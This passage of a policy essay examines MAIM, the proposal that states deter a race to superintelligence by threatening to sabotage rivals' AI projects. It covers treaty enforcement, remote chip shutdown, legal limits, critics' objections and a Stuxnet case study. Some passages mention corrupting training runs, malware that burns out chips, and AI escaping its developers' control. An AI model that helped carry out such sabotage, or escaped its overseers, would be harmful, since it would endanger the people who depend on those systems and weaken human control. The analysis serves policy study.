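| Accept, fight or sabotage | Full | Sabotage | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Without sabotage, the rising state chooses the modest program to avoid a war, and the declining state gets 0.5. When sabotage is available, the rising state no longer expects war, so it chooses the full program, and the declining state is worse off, with 0.43.

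Schram writes about improvements that rivals can see, such as announced upgrades, military exercises and deliberate leaks, and a secret tool doesn't embolden anyone. This matters when choosing a policy, because MAIM depends on rivals knowing that sabotage would work, whereas a government that wants sabotage only as a last alternative to war has reason to keep quiet about it.

### Sabotage as part of an AI agreement

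A halt on AI that binds only willing countries might not last long. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore allows enforcement, which would normally begin with sanctions, to escalate to sabotage and military strikes.

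The draft sets out a fast procedure for settling disputes before anyone resorts to force. When one member suspects another of cheating, the suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the host has 24 hours to open the site. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the "Protective Actions" that include sabotage. Scher and colleagues hope that this timetable is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they act.

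Under this procedure, an inspection needs the consensus of the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. As written, either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to drop the matter or act on its own evidence, which comes close to the standoff that the treaty is supposed to replace. The procedure looks much stronger against a third country that both want to stop.

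The draft also includes a milder alternative to sabotage, in which members might equip their chips with a mechanism that lets the council shut them off remotely if it can't verify what the chips are doing. A government that accepts this mechanism consents to the shutdown in advance, so nobody has to break into its data center. But Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

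Scher and colleagues' proposal also makes enforcement more urgent by letting countries keep their AI chips, under supervision, so that people can go on using existing AI. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still there, it might need much less time, and slower remedies might not work before it finished. Keeping AI has large benefits, but it also means relying more on sabotage or force.

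Without such a treaty, the world might end up in the standoff that Barnett and Scher call "Threat of Sabotage". It requires little cooperation, but it stays stable only if states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. They can probably do both while training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but they could lose either ability.

They rate the risk of war in this standoff as high, but no higher than under an American national project that races to control AI worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of a lasting bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under the sabotage regime and high under the national project. By their ratings, sabotage therefore looks better than a government-led race and worse than a coordinated halt. They leave open which methods of sabotage would work, whether these would cause escalation, and how quickly a state could build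 new data centers or chips. The answers would determine whether sabotage could cut a rise by the third that the first example requires.

### One state acting alone

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers sabotage with no treaty behind it. He wants the US government to run a simulation of how and when it could intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. This is an attempt to deny a rival the technology, since the United States would accept no equivalent limit on itself and China has broken no shared rule that Washington could claim to enforce.

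观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, lists four means that Stokes discusses: diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic. His ranking of the last two fits the argument for sabotage as a substitute for war. Wilkins reported that Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The word "might" is important because nobody has seen how a nuclear power responds to the sabotage of its most important AI project.

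Other parts of the CNAS report weaken the case for intervening. Stokes argues that building artificial general intelligence would not automatically make either country dominant, since the country that built it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. He doubts that Chinese developers pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does, and thinks they may never do so. He also warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. A president waiting for the right moment to intervene might therefore miss it, or act against a project that would have mattered little.

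At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says he admitted that the measures could drag the United States and China into full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might or might not use them later. The two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI security.

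The fiercest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat a military strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, a kind of launch that Delaney fears Washington would mistake for a nuclear attack. Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

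Hu wrote as a retired journalist, and said that officials would not publicly discuss such a showdown. 观察者网 was calmer, noting that a think tank's report is not a government decision. But it also said that openly discussing strikes on data centers poisons the atmosphere, and that technological competition is no reason for war. Both were reacting mainly to the idea of bombing. Hu set no red line for cyber sabotage, which is weak evidence that it would provoke less anger, because he may have chosen to write about the more shocking proposal.

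### What would make sabotage enforcement

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defense against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorizes force to deal with a threat to peace. It makes no exception for stopping a dangerous technology. Israel called its 1981 bombing of the Iraqi reactor self-defense, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter.

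The Charter predates malware, and the best-known attempt to apply existing law to it is the *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia and expanded in 2017. It is not binding, but governments and lawyers often consult it. The manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that counts as one. Malware that injures people or destroys equipment usually meets this test. Some of the experts thought that Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack on Iran. In that case, Iran would have had the right to respond with force, unless Stuxnet's makers could themselves claim self-defense.

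Using malware to burn out chips or wreck a power plant would probably be a use of force by this standard. Quietly corrupting a training run is harder to classify, because the hardware still works and the victim loses only time and money. The experts agreed that disabling another country's computers can violate its sovereignty even without physical damage, but they did not agree on how serious the loss has to be.

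Self-defense does not easily justify stopping a project early. Most of the experts would let a state act before an attack if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. They would not allow a strike on a state that lacks the means or the intention to attack. A government halfway through a training run may have neither. If the fear is that it will lose control of its AI, it may have no hostile intention.

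The law on countermeasures permits more. A state wronged by another may respond with otherwise unlawful acts if they are proportionate and meant to make the offender comply. Most of the experts thought such acts must stay below the use of force. A country that signs an AI treaty and cheats wrongs the other members, who might then lawfully interfere with its training run without damaging anything. A country that never signed has broken no promise to them. The draft agreement allows action against both, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that didn't join.

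The Security Council could fill that gap by authorizing action against a holdout state, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions. The legal case for enforcement would therefore be easiest to make against a country that none of the five would protect, and hardest against the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to justify as a countermeasure, because a state normally has to call on the offender to comply first, and it can't justify an operation that it denies carrying out. The UN Charter also forbids threatening force as well as using it, so a government could break the law just by promising to destroy a rival's data centers.

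Legal authority would be of little use if the evidence were wrong. The draft treaty would give Washington and Beijing everything its inspectors collect, so neither would have to rely on the other's spies. That is an advantage over a government acting alone on its own intelligence. But a refusal to admit inspectors would still be hard to interpret. Schram notes that Saddam had reason to fear that inspectors would document the extent and location of his armaments and that his enemies would use the information. An AI developer might likewise turn inspectors away to protect military or commercial secrets, and from outside it would look much like one hiding a forbidden project.

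## The case that sabotage threats make racing and war more likely

The main critics of MAIM agree with its supporters that a race to superintelligence could end in war, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would slow anyone down and expect them to frighten both sides further. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization that works on defense policy, made this case in March 2025, the month the proposal appeared. Others added to their case, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critics together that September.

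### Losing the program either way

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state threatened with sabotage gains little by giving in. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. If the state continues the program, the sabotage might fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values winning the race at 100 units more than halting, and loses 5 units by trying, whether or not it wins. If sabotage stops the attempt, the state is only 5 units worse off than if it had halted, so it should keep going unless the sabotage is more than 95% likely to work.

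David Abecassis of MIRI thinks sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. He expects developers to notice a corrupted training run and go back to an earlier saved version, and he thinks malware would destroy only some of a project's hardware before somebody cut the power. In two tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample.

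To deter a determined state, the saboteur might have to threaten more than the project. In this example, if an attack also did 40 worth of damage elsewhere, whether or not it stopped the project, a 55% chance of success would be enough to deter. But threatening that extra damage is deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate. He concedes in MAIM's favor that cautious leaders may avoid risking a large, probable loss even when the gamble looks worthwhile on average.

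Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a state races anyway. Rivals would tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, giving the racing state a reason to choose safer ones. The racing state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

The point about risky methods is a better answer than it may seem, because MAIM doesn't require a state to close its whole AI program. A state that avoids a recursion keeps its data centers and the products they run, and sabotage might wreck those too. If successful sabotage also destroyed an ordinary AI business worth 40, the chance of success needed to deter would fall from 95% to about 68%. A state therefore loses less by stopping short than by being sabotaged, as long as it believes its rival will stop short too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military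 Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling's view that deterrence requires assurances as well as threats. MAIM includes the threat from the start, but assuring a cautious state that it won't be overtaken requires verification that doesn't exist yet.

### Coercion and retaliation

Rehman and his coauthors also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard such sabotage as self-defense. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

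A sabotaged state probably won't agree that it was the aggressor, even if it was, and its own view will decide whether it retaliates. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide against sabotage because they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war, and the threat of sabotage would then fail to deter the United States.

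In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller considers how a country could deter attacks on its AI. He thinks threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI project to destroy the leader's more advanced one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to the rival's AI, and the rival might not believe the threat.

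Mueller says a government can make such a threat more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks recommends building data centers far from cities. A government that wants to avoid sabotage therefore has a reason to undo one of MAIM's main safety measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the saboteur doesn't rely on retaliation. The victim can still retaliate, although that danger is probably smaller for minor acts that the victim never traces.

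### Acting early on poor intelligence

Sabotage has to happen before a rival finishes building superintelligence, so governments have a reason to act early. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the 2025 RAND commentary's warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid attention and easily misreads what it sees.

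Even fairly good spies could produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that spies would report a real project 80% of the time and would wrongly report one 10% of the time when none existed. An alarm would then be right only about 30% of the time. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise that to 77%, but a government that thinks it has only weeks to act may not wait for it.

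Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it might move too fast for anyone to respond. They also want states to start with small attacks, which do less harm if the intelligence behind them is wrong, and they hope fear of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections.

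Abecassis argues that the hope for inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get them. The state could break the circle by threatening its rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in. He compares this to blackmail and says it appears to have no precedent.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states can begin with espionage and vague limits, then clarify those limits through talks. This is a fair answer if the talks can take years. But in a race that lasted only months, governments would have to make their most dangerous decisions while their intelligence was still poor.

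### Secrecy and fortification

A government that expects sabotage can hide its project, spread it over many sites and protect each one. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as a real option for the United States, combined with a promise of massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines and escalation. In the comments under their essay, a reader who defended MAIM agreed that all these steps would attract a state that wanted to escape it. Mazarr's essay also warns that threats of disruption may encourage secrecy and arms racing. (ChatGPT wrote that sentence, in a summary that Mazarr requested and then praised.)

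Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortification is costly, and that a government that chooses it over negotiation confirms its "belligerent intentions".

This last inference is shaky, because a government with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its data centers once somebody had started sabotaging them. Mueller takes nearly the opposite view of fortification, observing that most measures to protect AI add little offensive power that could frighten a rival. That holds if the rival fears the other country's existing weapons. But if it fears the system being trained inside a data center, guards are alarming because they may take away its last chance to intervene.

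The argument from cost is stronger. Protection uses up money and engineers, and Mueller expects private companies to resist the loss of efficiency unless somebody convinces them that they need the protection. Still, a rival may fear a slow project it can't see or reach more than a fast one it can. How far protection would slow an AI project is a technical question, and the answer may change as methods improve.

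### What made nuclear deterrence reliable

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation likely enough to deter an attack, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Some of these gaps matter more than others because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than avenging an attack.

| Nuclear deterrence | Threats against AI projects | Importance for MAIM |
|---|---|---|
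| A launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually | High, because rivals must choose when to act |
| States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge their power | High, because rivals must find the right project |
| The victim knows who attacked | The victim may be unable to trace an attack | Low for stopping a project, higher for sending a warning |
| Forces survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether they would survive an AI attack | Low before superintelligence exists |
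| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, or the owner may rebuild | High, because delay may not deter |
| Weapons rarely escape human control | Advanced AI might | Mixed, since it gives rivals another reason to act |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet share this view of AI | High, because an unnoticed threat can't deter |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that such comparisons judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They are right about the survival of forces, and largely right about attribution. But they also want to use small, early attacks to warn the other government that it has crossed a line. If that government blames an accident or the wrong country, it will misunderstand the warning.

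Mazarr's more basic complaint is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He credits the nuclear peace to the fact that neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. Waiting, usually the safest choice in a nuclear crisis, could therefore start to look dangerous.

### Recognizing the danger in time

MAIM also requires governments to see the danger early and feel sure enough about it to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Leaders would need to be very sure of the danger to reverse that view, and they may not be while their own country's AI is only slightly behind.

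China might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans develop the technology first, steal what it can and try to use it better. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual contest, in which the use and spread of AI matter as much as having the best model. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with artificial general intelligence could not safely conquer a nuclear power with well-prepared forces. Leaders who agree with him will have less reason to take extreme measures.

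Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers don't need to be convinced. Their job is to spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. Many American security analysts already know the argument about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think we should assume that Chinese analysts do too.

But a government can have an attack ready without having a policy on when to use it. While its leaders remain unconvinced, they won't threaten anybody, so the other side can race without expecting sabotage. If those leaders then suddenly become alarmed, they may attack without warning, using the tools their agencies have prepared. This is close to the unstructured preemption that MAIM is meant to prevent. The objection therefore largely holds, at least until the governments have talked about what they would do.

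### Dangers of the race and dangers of the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of these criticisms by saying that their critics are really complaining about the race to superintelligence. One way to test this is to ask what would change if nobody threatened sabotage.

Much of the danger would remain without threats of sabotage. Governments would still fear a rival's lead, spies would still make mistakes, and an AI could still escape its developers' control. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence or to deny them to a rival. Either motive could exist without such threats. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security.

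Other dangers would probably shrink. States would have less reason to hide and fortify their projects, though they would still need to guard against thieves and terrorists. They would also have less reason to rush to finish before an attack, and an ordinary power failure at a data center would look less suspicious. Less sabotage would also mean less retaliation. The reply therefore works well against the complaint about poor intelligence and less well against the complaints about secrecy and retaliation.

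How much safer the world would be without sabotage threats depends on why nobody was making them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a world in which frightened states can still sabotage each other but have agreed on no limits or warnings. The absence of threats wouldn't make that world much safer. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Mazarr compares MAIM with a world in which the United States and China have promised not to attack each other's AI and can survive an attack if the promise is broken. MAIM looks better than the first world and, if the promises are believable, worse than the second. Much of the dispute is about which of the two is the realistic alternative to MAIM.

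MAIM would also affect how long the tension lasted. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, delaying superintelligence for years might prolong that period, unless inspections reduced the uncertainty. Brundage would worry more about speed, because developers in a hurry have less time to make their systems safe.

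### Restraint, resilience and riding out the race

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and factories would still need to make the products, so a lead in AI would take years to turn into power. On this view, states are more likely to face a growing series of accidents, cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons than a sudden takeover by a rival.

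Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. He doesn't expect promises alone to create trust, so he also wants better intelligence on AI projects and enough American investment to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity and infrastructure, and preparing society to keep functioning through a disaster.

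Parts of this plan conflict. Mazarr wants transparency about American intentions but also suggests hiding some AI facilities. Mueller acknowledges the general problem that a state can't protect itself as much as possible and also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable. Openness about technology may calm a rival but could also make it better able to attack.

Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what artificial general intelligence would do for its military. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because companies make them to attract investment. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how a temporary lead could become a lasting one, as evidence that governments can't ignore the danger. Such public statements by leading developers make it harder to reassure rival countries.

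*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a related plan based on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled military capabilities. The plan is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

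Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience, measuring a country's success in AI by the benefits it accumulates minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that handles those problems well might come out ahead without building the most advanced system first. A government that thinks it can survive being second has less reason to sabotage the leader.

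If a state races anyway, Mazarr would have the United States watch it closely, keep pace and stay able to retaliate against an attack, but leave its AI project alone. Frelinger and Mueller would let the race continue and prepare to blunt any military advantage that results. Both plans make sense if the racing state controls its AI and gains power from it slowly, but they offer much less if a lead grows too quickly for anyone to build countermeasures or if the AI escapes control. Threatening to retaliate against a government would not stop an AI that no longer obeys it. Mazarr's plan includes work on AI control, but it gives the United States no way to make another country do that work.

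Abecassis shares many of these criticisms of MAIM but would keep deterrence and set the red line much earlier, at making the most advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. States could monitor these activities more easily than AI research, and could act against a racing state before it trained a dangerous system. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also mean threatening factories and data centers that had not yet produced anything dangerous, which many governments would find hard to justify.

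## How much time Stuxnet bought

Supporters and critics of sabotage disagree about how long it can delay a program. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's Natanz plant between about 2007 and 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

The operation began as a substitute for war. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz, while the Bush administration thought another war was politically impossible after Iraq. Negotiations might fail and give Iran time to enrich more uranium. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation. Aanonsen warns that much of this history depends on secretive and selective sources. The malware's code and international inspectors' reports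 are firmer evidence, but neither directly shows how much time Iran lost.

### How a centrifuge cascade works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in fast, thin-walled rotors. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move towards the wall and leave a little more uranium-235 near the center.

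One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade. The machines form stages, and each stage sends enriched gas forward to the next and depleted gas back to the previous one. A cascade at Natanz had 164 machines.

Iran enriched uranium with the IR-1, a centrifuge copied from an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. The fullest public account of what Stuxnet did to these machines is *To kill a centrifuge* (2013), by the security specialist Ralph Langner. According to Langner, the IR-1 was very unreliable, and Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the cascade so that the others could keep running. Cutting off several in the same stage raised the gas pressure, so Iran added exhaust valves to release the excess. Langner thinks Iran could not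 have kept enriching uranium without this protection system.

### The two versions of Stuxnet

The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says that a Dutch agent installed this version at Natanz in the fall of 2007. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop. Meanwhile, it shut valves so that gas flowed into the cascade but could not get out, and the pressure rose.

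The malware also monitored the centrifuges and stopped each attack before the damage became catastrophic. If it had let the gas solidify, it could have destroyed hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the strain to break rotors early, perhaps long after an attack had ended.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the speed of the rotors. The new version sped them up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they shake and may break.

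Langner found that only the earlier version of Stuxnet replayed recorded readings to operators, though many histories, including Aanonsen's, say that operators saw them while the rotors changed speed. The later version, which changed the rotor speeds, suspended the normal control program, so any display of rotor speed would have stayed at its last normal value. Langner adds that staff could have noticed the attack just by taking off their ear protection, since 164 machines slowing down and speeding up again obviously change the noise.

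The later version could also copy itself between computers, which made it better at reaching its target but easier to discover. Langner suspects that the attackers added this ability because they had lost their direct route into the plant or needed to reach equipment that other contractors had installed. Stuxnet apparently infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010.

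### Counting the broken centrifuges

Outsiders had to infer the damage from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly recorded how many cascades were running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared several of these reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a paper for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

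The clearest trouble was in one section of the plant, which had 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades containing 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed.

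Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. At that rate, a plant of 8,692 machines would lose about 220 every three months. A loss of 1,000 in three months would be between four and five times that, although only slightly more than Iran might expect to lose in a normal year.

The code gives good reason to suspect Stuxnet. Its normal operating frequency matched the IR-1's almost exactly, and its top speed was close to the most the rotor could survive. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the particular power-supply equipment the code targeted. They also thought it possible that Iran had filled that section with badly made centrifuges, but did not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing.

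President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Both had an obvious reason to understate the damage, so their statements don't settle how much time Stuxnet bought.

Iran produced low-enriched uranium faster in the three months when the damage appeared than in the previous three. It kept up the higher rate for many months, but it had to feed more gas into the plant for the same output, a sign that the centrifuges were working less efficiently. Six of the damaged section's cascades were still out of service in August 2010. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy the plant quickly, but might have succeeded for a while if it was meant to cause limited damage and stay hidden.

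### One or two years, or hardly any

Officials gave the longest estimates. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in June 2012 that the Obama administration had internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical. The administration did not publish its calculations, and the officials who described the operation to Sanger had reason to make it sound successful.

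Langner also estimated a setback of about two years, though he accepts that Stuxnet did not sharply cut production. He thinks the attackers chose a "low-yield weapon" that would shorten the life of the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so he thinks even destroying every running machine would not have delayed Iran by more than two years. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

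Langner doesn't show how he arrived at his estimate of two years, and he says nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. There is some support for the effect on morale. Sanger reported that Iran, unable to find the cause of the failures, shut down large parts of the plant and fired some of its scientists. Engineers lose time when they search for a fault they didn't cause, but inspectors can't measure that loss by counting centrifuges.

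*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed. According to Langner, Iran could already mass-produce the IR-1 centrifuge by the time the attacks began, which supports her view of the timing.

Barzashka goes further and suggests that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports her argument that it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that Iran had since added centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her point that this happened "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Such false confidence would be a serious problem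 for any government that relies on sabotage to delay a weapons program. But growth after an attack doesn't show that the attack caused it. Iran had been adding centrifuges before anyone found Stuxnet and would probably have added more anyway.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes a middle position on the delay in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* quotes his conclusion that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

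Lindsay concludes that weapons like Stuxnet slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many people had claimed the opposite, that the internet would let weak states cripple strong ones cheaply and anonymously. He argues that turning malware into a weapon that breaks a particular machine is complicated. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and Zero Day reports that they tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, before Bush approved the operation. Lindsay's conclusion is less encouraging for anyone who hopes the United States or China could use such weapons against the other, since both are strong.

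In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, estimated what Stuxnet cost each side and how much each side valued success. She found that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But both sides probably valued success at around a hundred times what they spent, so neither is likely to have based its decisions on cost. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might be equally willing to pay for an expensive operation with a modest effect.

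### Why the estimates differ

These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

| Assessment | What it measures | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration officials | Delay to the program | Not published | 18 months to two years |
| Albright and colleagues | Broken centrifuges | Normal breakage | About 1,000 replaced, but output rose |
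| Langner | Wear on machines and staff | Destroying the running machines at once | About two years |
| Barzashka | Enrichment and Iran's later capacity | Iran's earlier performance | Small effect, perhaps a net benefit to Iran |
| Lindsay | Enrichment rate | The claim that malware transforms warfare | A temporary slowdown at best |
| Slayton | Cost and value to each side | The attackers against the defender | Costlier for the attackers |

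An estimate based only on the broken centrifuges gives a much shorter delay than the officials' estimates. If all 1,000 had been enriching uranium, Iran took six months to replace them, and the plant needed 4,000 machines for its usual output, the plant would have lost an eighth of a year's production, or about six and a half weeks. A delay of 18 months would have to include other losses, such as the time engineers spent searching for the fault or the production lost because they hesitated to install new machines.

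A growing stock of uranium doesn't rule out a delay, however, since it might have grown faster without the sabotage. The Cato Institute says Iran's low-enriched uranium increased from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, an average of nearly 1,500 kilograms a year. If sabotage delayed Iran by 18 months, then without it Iran would have reached the same total in three and a half years, by producing about 2,100 kilograms a year, over 40% more.

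It is hard to say whether Iran could have done this. Langner estimates that the IR-1 performed at half its theoretical capacity at best, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But he thinks a likely reason is that Iran ran the machines at low pressure to protect their weak rotors. Poor engineering may therefore explain much of the shortfall that a generous estimate of Stuxnet's effect would attribute to sabotage.

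The estimates also cover different periods and causes. Barzashka assessed the 2009 version, and there is no good public measure of the earlier version's effect. Other efforts were under way at the same time, including sanctions and the sale of tampered parts. Meir Dagan, the departing head of the Mossad, said in January 2011 that Iran would not have a bomb before 2015, but he was describing the combined effect of all the program's difficulties.

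The public evidence fits a disruption of months better than a delay of two years. It can't rule out the longer figure, because the largest losses might have been work that never took place. A government trying to learn how long it had delayed the program would face the same problem, unless its spies could still see inside the plant.

A short delay may be worth having if it leaves time for something else, such as diplomacy. Zero Day describes the aim as slowing enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program in November 2013, more than three years after Stuxnet was discovered, and it is unclear how much the malware contributed. Stuxnet may also have helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz in those years. If so, it gave diplomacy more time even if it barely slowed the centrifuges, but the evidence for this is again mainly what officials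 told journalists.

### Attempts against North Korea

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried and failed to attack North Korea's nuclear weapons program with a relative of Stuxnet about five years earlier. The developers designed it to activate on computers with Korean-language settings, but American agents could not get it onto the core machines that ran the weapons program because North Korea's communications were so isolated. Natanz had no internet connection either, but people carried equipment and files into the plant, while North Korea gave outsiders far fewer ways in.

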